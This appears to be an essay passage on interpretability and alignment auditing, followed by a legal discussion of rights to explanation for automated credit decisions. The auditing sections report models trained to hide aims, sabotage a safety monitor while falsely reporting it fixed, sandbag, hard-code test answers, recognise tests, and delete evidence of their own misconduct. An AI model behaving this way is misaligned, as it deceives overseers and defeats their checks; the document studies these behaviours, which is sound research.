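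One objection to waiting for a theory is that companies release models every few months. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term repairs are often necessary. Attempts to repair emergent misalignment provide evidence both for short-term repairs and for the need for a theory. Wang and colleagues reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score from about 15% to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. Domingues and colleagues also mention repairs that only hid the problem, so that the model passed the standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts.

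### How the two kinds of study help each other

Research on mechanisms and research on training overlap. Biderman, Saphra and Barez signed the position paper and also worked on the survey by Barez and colleagues, which has a chapter on learning dynamics. Biderman and colleagues themselves count one piece of mechanistic work as a success. By looking inside a model at many stages of training, researchers found that induction heads, the components that continue a pattern such as ABABA, form abruptly early on, at the same time as the model gets better at learning from its prompt.

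Knowing how a network developed during training can also correct a misinterpretation of the finished network. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class of picture. These neurons harm performance, and later work showed that they are left over from an early phase of training. They once seemed the natural place to start an explanation, and someone with only the final weights could easily have mistaken them for the central part of the mechanism.

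Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue for a mathematical theory of training that they call learning mechanics. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, because researchers can record every weight and every step. The obstacle is complexity, and physicists have often found simple laws for complicated systems. Developers can already use one result to adjust a network's settings as it gets wider, so that they can tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one.

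On this view, interpretability finds phenomena for the theory to explain, such as the circles in the addition network, which prompted mathematical work on why training produces them. The theory could in turn establish when interpretability's assumptions hold, for example that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. Simon and colleagues concede that their theory is too low-level to deal with meaning on its own, and that extending it to large language models will take considerable time. A law predicting that fine-tuning on insecure code will make a model malicious in other settings is presumably a long way off.

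Interpretability can already help with the narrower job of checking data before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) work with preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. Developers use these data to shape a model's manner after its main training. The method uses sparse autoencoder features to find concepts that are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. It shows these concepts to the developer, who can then decide which ones the model should learn.

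The mathematics of this kind of training makes it possible to block a lesson. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward and β limits how far the model may move. Suppose that a plain answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, that the data reward the flattering one by 1 more, and that β = 1. The odds become e¹ to 1, so the model flatters 73% of the time. If the developer finds that 0.8 of the extra reward is for the flattery itself and subtracts it, the odds fall to e^0.2 to 1, or 55%. Whatever else was better about that answer still counts.

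To test such corrections, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality in 5% of the data for a model with eight billion weights. Subtracting the unwanted reward greatly reduced the traits, as did two other methods. Deleting the offending words was less reliable for traits spread thinly across a whole answer. The researchers already knew which traits to look for in this experiment, so Dolci, a widely used public set of preference data, was a better test of the method. There they found that training on the data made models easier to talk out of their safety rules.

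This method comes close to predicting how fine-tuning will change a model by using the model's own features to examine the training data. It works when what the model learns leaves a recognisable trace in the text. People and classifiers found no such trace in the numbers generated by the owl-preferring teacher model, and a list of concepts would probably not have revealed one either.

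## Auditing language models for hidden aims

Wang and colleagues already knew that their fine-tuned models misbehaved when they looked for the features responsible, and Bhalla and colleagues had planted the traits they later removed. Someone checking a commercial model before release doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Researchers can test how well such checks work with an auditing game, in which one group gives a model a hidden aim and another group tries to discover it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

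### The model and the four teams

Developers often train a chatbot to score highly with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude the aim of scoring highly with reward models whether or not this helped the user, and invented 52 biases for it to exploit. In two examples from VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the fictional reward models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, however unsuitable, and to Python code with variable names in a style that Python programmers normally avoid.

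The researchers trained the model in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on invented documents describing the biases, then trained it to give answers that exploited most of them, keeping a few back. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing. This last stage suited the hidden aim, because one of the biases was strongly against answers admitting that training with reward models can distort a model's behaviour. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the three stages with an open model.

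The model was not trained to exploit some of the biases, so its behaviour on them shows whether it learned an aim or only a set of habits. The open replication exploited these biases too, although its training had only described them.

Four teams then investigated the original model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer might, and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said audits of this kind take a team a few days. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of the two the other teams needed.

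### Features, documents and questions

Researchers who examined the model with sparse autoencoders found features that became active when the hidden aim was affecting its answers, even on innocent requests. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the autoencoder had also been trained on the planted documents. That presumably made it more likely to have features for the biases. They used a standard autoencoder that had never processed those documents and found one promising feature in their copy of the model. It was active on the planted documents and where the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. In the original Llama model, though, it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. They didn't run their own auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped someone who wasn't already looking for these biases.

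Searching the training data was more direct, since the documents described the biases openly. Anthropic's later AI auditors relied heavily on this method when they played the same game. Tracing the behaviour back to its cause was unusually easy here, because the researchers had written the cause down and left it in the data. The same search would find nothing in the number sequences that made a model prefer owls.

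Questioning the model worked only in roundabout ways. The researchers had trained it to keep its secret when it spoke as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's next message. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". The researchers could also have it continue a text about the assistant, such as one that began to explain why it kept putting chocolate in recipes. Revealing text appeared in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second. These rates are more useful than they look, because sampling is cheap. The chance of at least one revealing answer in 100 tries at 1.2% is

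1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70,

and 20 tries at 11.4% give a chance of about 0.91. An auditor would still have to recognise the revealing answer. These methods don't need the weights, but they do need control over the exact text the model continues, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

Neither method worked on the open copy once Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it to hide its aim. After that training it gave almost no revealing answers, though it had talked freely about reward models before. The methods may therefore have succeeded on the original model mainly because of how its makers trained it to conceal the aim, and that success may not extend to language models in general.

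### AI auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI system that can start afresh each time. It had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and found the model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another system combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to finding the aim.

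This seems to be the clearest evidence that internal tools helped in this game, though the researchers developed their system on the same game they used to test it. They tried to avoid tailoring the system to that game, but accept that the scores may not carry over to others.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, making up citations, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They did this by training the model either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then trained it not to confess, either using only answers that kept the secret or also penalising answers that gave it away. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour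 and training methods.

An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of the guesses was right:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper that wrote many varied openings | 58.0% |
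| The model writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Words put at the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from a separate automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the methods in the top half of the table examines the model's internals. The five tools that do averaged a 46.9% success rate on the easiest group of models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the milder training against confession. With the harsher training, they did worse than chat alone, by about 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained models.

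Sparse autoencoders helped the investigator find some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, but in 8 with autoencoder features, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. Writing the start of the model's reply for it worked better still, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts. None of the internal tools helped with another model, which praised only the work of Anthropic's researchers. The investigator identified that behaviour when the model wrote messages from imaginary users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

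Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help the investigator. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder correctly identified features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty was counterproductive because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

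The benchmark is generous, because a real auditor who submitted ten accusations, one of them correct, would leave the developer with nine to rule out. There was also something to find in every model, so the scores don't show how often the tools would wrongly flag a harmless one. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might use the internal evidence better.

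### The same habit, trained in different ways

The differences between groups of models in AuditBench could arise simply because some of them showed the behaviour more strongly. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. A "model organism" is a model trained to have a known fault, named by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

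Researchers trained three harmless habits into small open models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each habit by seven methods, adjusting the training until the versions of each model showed the habit about equally often. Nearly all versions showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version's.

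The versions still differed greatly in how easily internal tools could reveal the habit. One of these tools, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. An investigator using it identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time in the reference versions. The researchers had made the reference versions by changing some of the data in a normal stage of training, so that the model learned the habit along with everything else. This is probably closer to how an unwanted trait would arise in a commercial model than adding special training at the end is.

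The habit was also harder to detect in a second model that had learned it from the outputs of the first. The average success rate fell to 16.3%, although the second model showed the habit about as often. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial documents and conversations have an unnatural style, which leaves a mark that the tools can detect. A model that learns only from another's ordinary answers wouldn't pick up this mark.

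No training method consistently made habits the easiest or hardest to uncover, and the rankings changed with the habit and the model. The tools worked best when they could compare a model with a version from before it learned the habit, but developers of large commercial models often have no such version. The tested models had only about a billion weights, and none of the habits involved deception, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger systems.

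These results make the 2025 game look less impressive, since its model had learned its biases from invented documents and document-trained models were the easiest to audit in AuditBench. How much assurance a clean internal scan gives depends on how a fault would have entered the model. An auditor who doesn't know whether there is a fault can't know that either, but the training records might narrow down the possibilities.

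### Audits that only watch behaviour

Auditors can catch a model that doesn't hide its aims even if they don't examine its internals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the lists of deceptive phrases the monitor was supposed to detect and reported that the problem was fixed.

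An automated program held about 2,100 test conversations, and Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results. Bowman identified all five models correctly. He estimated a chance of over 97% that each saboteur was sabotaging the company, and under 50% for each harmless model.

The program's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but these findings were lost among thousands of conversations that showed other kinds of erratic behaviour. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything or to recognise tests, which made the audit easier to pass.

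Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, is harder to catch. In a trial round described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team spent 40 hours examining five models. It gave the three honest models a low chance of sandbagging, between 15% and 30%. The best evidence against one of the two sandbagging models was a set of programming answers with obviously deliberate mistakes. The team only partly succeeded in identifying the other, which aroused suspicion by claiming that ice is a mixture of gases on a test outside the formal part of the game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also warns against inferring sandbagging when extra training or prompting improves a model's score, because honest models sometimes improve too.

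### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In September 2025, Anthropic published the results of one such investigation of a commercial model in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model. According to the report, the model behaved very well in tests and often remarked that it was being tested. In about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, it made such a remark or refused to continue. The UK government's AI Security Institute found such remarks in 16.6% of its own scenarios, up from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

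Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results were hard to interpret because the model could recognise tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that this partly explained its low rates of deception.

Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of activation that stood for this recognition. Some were sparse autoencoder features, including one for "fake or suspicious content" that had grown stronger during training. They found others by subtraction:

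d = (activations after "The following is a fictional scenario") − (activations after "The following is a real scenario").

They then suppressed these patterns while the model worked, using the kind of steering that Wang and colleagues had applied to the villain feature. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model did something it shouldn't:

| Test | Remarked that it was a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with a pattern suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
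|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that proved its own misconduct, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a pattern. Suppressing random features of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. However, the researchers couldn't rule out that their patterns combined recognising a test with behaving ethically, in which case suppressing them would have weakened both.

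Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that it was still at least as well behaved as its predecessors. The sabotage scenarios clearly support the second conclusion, but the tempting scenarios don't, because with only 100 scenarios a difference between 9% and 11% could easily be chance. An earlier version of the same model sometimes did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 after the same treatment.

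The researchers also used a method that needs only the models' output scores. It exaggerates whatever has changed between an old model and a new one:

amplified score = new score + α · (new score − old score).

Suppose a reply can either mention a test or carry on as normal, and mentioning it scores 2 points lower than carrying on in the old model and 1 point lower in the new one. The old model then mentions the test 12% of the time and the new one 27%. With α = 1, the amplified score is −1 + (−1 + 2) = 0, so the probability is 50%. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and earlier, which suggests that the unamplified model sometimes recognised them without saying so.

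Why the model had learned to do this is a backward question, and Anthropic didn't have a full answer. It suspected that the cause was training on a wider range of examples that resembled the tests, but comparing copies of the model saved at different points in training only partly supported this. An outside expert who received only the finished weights would have found the features but could not have observed how they developed during training.

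### How much the internal evidence weighed

The internal findings played a limited part in the decision to release Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic assigns each model a safety level that determines its protections, and it chose Sonnet 4.5's level using automated tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and autonomous work. The company could not rule out that the model needed the stricter protections of its third level, so it applied them as a precaution. The internal evidence helped Anthropic decide how much to trust its tests of the model's aims. The card recommends making such internal audits a standard part of testing before release. It also concedes that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to predict its behaviour in the real world.

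Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, came with more evidence of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten, a probe for test recognition was active between 8% and 17% of the time, depending on the experiment. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports that the model recognised a test without saying so in 7.6% of interactions. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, reports that features for rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. Anthropic found no coherent hidden aims, but it did not consider the remaining risk negligible. It also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before its own staff could use the model as an agent. The interpretability team took part in that review, which gave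 evidence from the model's internals a formal role in a decision, though only one about use inside the company.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". If the researchers labelled the features correctly, this rules out one innocent explanation, that the model failed to notice it was breaking a rule. The company still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's aims as very low. Anthropic (2026) corrected the card's summary on 25 June because it had given the rating as "low". The release announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, cites automated behavioural tests, but not the internal evidence, for its claim that the model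 rarely misbehaves.

For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating from very low to low. It said that a series of incidents involving the behaviour of models in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Interpretability may help to explain those incidents, but Anthropic changed its official assessment because of how the models had behaved.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also seems to have depended on behaviour. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had cancelled a release planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Testers can observe both faults in what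 a model writes and does. OpenAI may also have looked inside the model, but the reported reasons didn't require it. OpenAI could stop the release without proving that the model had a hidden aim, and a company that waited for such proof would presumably have released it.

### Nanda's argument

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Neel Nanda responds to the common argument that a deceptive model can fake good behaviour, so only looking inside it can reliably reveal the deception. Amodei's essay makes a version of this argument. Nanda agrees that a model can fake good behaviour, but he doesn't expect interpretability or any other current approach to be highly reliable against a very capable system. Interpretability tools leave part of every network unexplained, and finding no sign of deception doesn't show that there is none. Nanda still wants developers to invest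 in interpretability, as one layer of defence among several that might each catch what the others miss.

The auditing studies mostly support him. In AuditBench, no tool found even 60% of the planted behaviours, and Szablewski and colleagues made a habit much harder to detect just by changing how a model learned it. A developer could make the problem worse by training a model until a probe no longer detects deception. According to Astral Codex Ten, a model that benefits from using a concept may then represent it in a way the probe doesn't detect.

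Conversely, behavioural tests can mislead, as Barez and colleagues warn. Sonnet 4.5 is the best real example, although nobody found evidence that it was trying to deceive anyone. It got a perfect score on the tempting scenarios, and only the experiments on its activations indicated how much of that score depended on recognising the test.

Better behavioural tests could have given part of the answer. When Anthropic filtered out obviously unrealistic messages from its automated auditor, signs that the model recognised a test fell by about 25% and misbehaviour rose by about 5%. But a developer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the scenarios are realistic enough, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Internal evidence was useful here for checking the tests, which is a more limited task than detecting deception and doesn't require a complete account of the model.

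The games used to assess interpretability have a similar difficulty. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the pragmatic approach that Nanda's team adopted later in 2025, agrees with judging tools by their results on practice tasks, but objects that the team didn't explain how researchers would notice that a practice task no longer had much to do with the real problem. This may already be true of tasks that use models trained on invented documents.

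A second safeguard adds less if it fails on the same models as the first. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 30% of models with hidden aims and internal tools miss 60%. If the two fail independently, together they miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. If the internal tools miss every model that the behavioural tests miss, together they still miss 30%, the same as the behavioural tests alone. AuditBench gives some reason to worry about this overlap. On the conversation-trained models with the harsher training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Internal tools did least to expose these models, which had learned to hide their aims when questioned.

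## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A person turned down by a model usually has only a letter to go on, whereas Anthropic's auditors work for the company that made the model and can spend days examining it. European and American law entitle such people to an explanation in some cases, and how much interpretability could add depends on what the explanation has to contain. The leading European case began with the refusal of a €10-a-month phone contract.

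### Good credit on paper

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, called CK in the court papers, a new or extended contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK how the assessment worked. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from adding to what it had already told her. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company had given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

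In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had complied. CK sued again. The Vienna court that heard her case found clear signs that the company's information was wrong. The information suggested that CK had very good credit, yet she had been refused the contract based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

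The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least the data about CK that it had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also thought the company should provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure European law required.

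### What the company has to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions about them that a machine makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The rule covered Dun & Bradstreet even though the company had only supplied a score and the phone operator had refused the contract. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, since a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it to accept or reject a customer.

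The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, reasoning from the purpose of the information. The GDPR lets people dispute an automated decision and put their own view, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore recognised a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation isn't enough. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision because its model is too complicated.

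The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a simpler explanation as sufficient, in which the company tells CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. The judges made this suggestion for profiling like CK's, not as a general requirement. The press release on the judges' ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how it used them.

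Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this blanket rule. A company that invokes trade secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, so a judge could examine the expert's list of scores even if CK never saw it.

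The judges also said that CK could demand the credit profile behind the refusal. If that profile did differ from the result the company had given her, the company would have to explain the difference. The Vienna court still had to decide the dispute.

The right could change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

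### A counterfactual explanation, worked through

Suppose a company grades three facts about each customer from 0 to 100 and gives them equal weight:

score = (grade for age + grade for time at address + grade for district) / 3.

A customer needs 50 to get a phone contract. The grades, which are invented, are as follows:

| Fact | Grades |
|---|---|
| Age | under 30: 40; 30 to 49: 60; 50 or over: 70 |
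| Years at current address | under 3: 30; 3 or 4: 45; 5 or more: 60 |
| District | North: 80; Centre: 50; South: 20 |

The customer is 27 and has lived for two years at her address in the Centre. Her score is (40 + 30 + 50)/3 = 40, so the company refuses her.

Knowing that the three facts have equal weight explains little about the decision, because most of the rule is in the grades. If the company gave the Centre a grade of 80, she would score 50 and get the contract, although the weights would still be equal.

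A counterfactual explanation is more useful. Any one of these changes would have brought her to exactly 50:

- living at the same address for five years or more;
- living in the North;
- being 50 or over.

If the company's file lists two years at her address but the true figure is six, she knows that this mistake is why she was refused, and she can have it corrected. If the file is right, she can work out that she will pass in three years, when she turns 30 and has been at her address for five years. She also knows that the company counts her age and district, and a lawyer may want to check whether that is legal.

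The company doesn't need a mechanistic account to produce a counterfactual explanation, which describes what the model would do with a different input. There are only 27 combinations of grades, so it can run the formula on all of them. With a neural network, it could change one fact at a time and run the model again.

The customer still doesn't know why her district counts. The counterfactuals would be the same whether the company had found that more people in the Centre left bills unpaid or a manager had guessed it. They also don't show how well the grade predicts whether she would pay. Moving to the North would not change her income or savings.

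The Vienna court seems to have had this gap in mind, because its questions to the Court of Justice included whether the company must say where its parameters and input variables came from. The Court's answer covers how a company uses a person's data to reach a result, but doesn't address where the parameters and variables came from. A company could probably satisfy the judgment without explaining how it arrived at its grades.

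The company may also have some choice about which counterfactual to offer. It could mention the customer's time at her address and leave out her age, since either statement would be true on its own. The lender with two equally good circuits for its credit model had a similar choice. To prevent this, a court could require the company to list every change to a single fact that would have got her the contract, which is easy with three facts and harder with eighty.

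### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas's (2018) law review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* distinguishes two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive when people can follow a rule but can't see why it should hold. To illustrate the second complaint, they quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast, a rule that anyone could understand but would still find baffling.

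A real scoring system from the 1970s or early 1980s, which Selbst and Barocas take from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, included this scale for time at an address:

| Time at present address | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |

An applicant who stayed at the same address would not get back to 39 points for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use the system to show how hard it is to explain such rules briefly without leaving something out. But the rule on time at an address is easy to follow and hard to make sense of. Someone who had been at an address for two years would have scored 12 points more if they had moved the month before. A lender could truthfully offer that as a counterfactual explanation, and the applicant would reasonably ask why moving would have raised their score.

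Selbst and Barocas argue that the two complaints need different remedies. People need a description of an inscrutable model's rules, but when a model is nonintuitive they need to know why it has those rules, which means asking how its makers developed it. Selbst and Barocas think the law and interpretability research have both concentrated on inscrutability. This seems true of mechanistic interpretability, which could make an inscrutable model's rules possible to follow and still leave people with rules like Taylor's.

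Once people can read a rule, they usually judge it by whether it sounds reasonable. Selbst and Barocas accept that this catches blatant cases, but it works badly for patterns that are real but strange, which are a large part of what makes machine learning useful. Requiring rules to reflect causes rather than correlations would not solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. A reviewer who relies on how a rule sounds will therefore reject some good rules because they seem odd, and may approve a bad one because it seems familiar. Records of how the developers built and tested the model would help the reviewer tell good rules from bad ones.

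### Zerilli's case for short explanations

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli argues that a good explanation need not describe what happens inside the model. He starts from how people justify their own decisions. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to hear that the council believes the ban will protect the local parks. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains, though scans would be closer to the mechanism. Brains are also too complex to follow step by step, so Zerilli sees no reason to demand more of a machine that does an official's job, unless something about the machine calls for it.

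On this view, an explanation is usually good enough if it is short and lets people predict what the system will do. Prediction matters because giving a reason implies that the same reason would produce the same decision again. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules. Zerilli finds it useful to describe a machine's rules as if they were beliefs, though he doesn't think machines literally have beliefs.

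One of his examples is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The statement "it takes snow as a sign of a wolf" leaves out the network's layers and weights but is enough to show that the classification is unjustified. Another is a tool that American authorities used to estimate whether offenders would commit further crimes. It drew on 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from just a person's age and number of previous convictions.

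Zerilli's test works well in CK's case. The information she received predicted that she would pass, but the operator refused her, so the explanation was bad whatever the formula looked like. She could make this comparison only because she knew both results. Someone who knew only that they had been turned down would need a court to compare the explanation with other people's scores, as the expert had proposed.

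The test is weaker when an explanation predicts well for the wrong reason. Zerilli considers a model that uses criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race, and an explanation that gives race as the reason for a high score. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real pattern. But it would be hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's demand for the principles "actually applied", since the model never used race. To dispute the right factors, an affected person would also need to know which ones the model used. An account of the mechanism is clearly useful here because it can show which of two equally predictive explanations describes the model.

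Zerilli also assumes good faith, because he considers the systems he has in mind too simple to have deceptive motives. This is reasonable for a credit score. But a company might ask a language model why it refused somebody, and the model's stated reasons could be false, as some were in *Pando*.

Zerilli makes three exceptions of his own. People need a deeper account when the short one doesn't predict reliably, when they have to repair a fault, or when the model relies on a correlation that nobody understands. He takes the last exception from Selbst and Barocas, and concedes that even a fairly rich account of the system may not settle whether the decision was justified.

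### The AI Act and the American duty to give reasons

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a further right to an explanation. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the "high-risk" uses listed in an annex to the Act, including assessing creditworthiness, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, notes that the developer has to give them the information they need but doesn't have to answer requests itself. It also notes that the right applies even when a human took part in the decision. This right would therefore probably have covered Amsterdam's Smart Check, whose flags went to a member of staff,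 though the GDPR right might not have.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main duties for the listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but it didn't amend Article 86. In the revised timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, every provision without a date of its own applies from 2 August 2026, so the right under Article 86 appears to be in force already.

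The Act's right to an explanation may not help much yet. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, and a company could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until they apply. The Act also doesn't cover systems in use before the postponed date unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A person refused credit in late 2026 would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

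American law has required reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant "specific reasons". Under the regulations, which Selbst and Barocas describe, the lender has to state the principal reasons and can't merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A model form lists 24 possible reasons, such as "length of employment" and "no credit file". The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but the official commentary on the rules says the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

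Under these rules, a lender may have to choose arbitrarily which reasons to give. Taylor imagined an applicant who falls one point short in a system that adds up points for eight factors. One more point on any factor would have been enough, so all eight are principal reasons, even if the lender lists only four.

Congress also wanted the duty to discourage discrimination. Selbst and Barocas think it does little beyond exposing the most blatant cases, because refused applicants learn only about their own applications and can't tell whether the lender refuses Black applicants more often than White ones with similar finances.

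Selbst and Barocas described the rules as they stood in 2018. Regulators can rewrite their regulations and withdraw their guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself, so only Congress can repeal it.

### Where a mechanistic account would help

The three duties ask for different things:

| Duty | Decisions it covers | What the person is owed | Use of a mechanistic account |
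|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated, with serious effects | A plain account of the procedure and principles actually applied | Checking that the plain account is true of a complex model |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a high-risk system, even if a human decides | The system's part in the decision and the main elements of the decision | Showing what drove the system's output, but not what staff did with it |
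| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit | The principal reasons | Finding which factors really counted |

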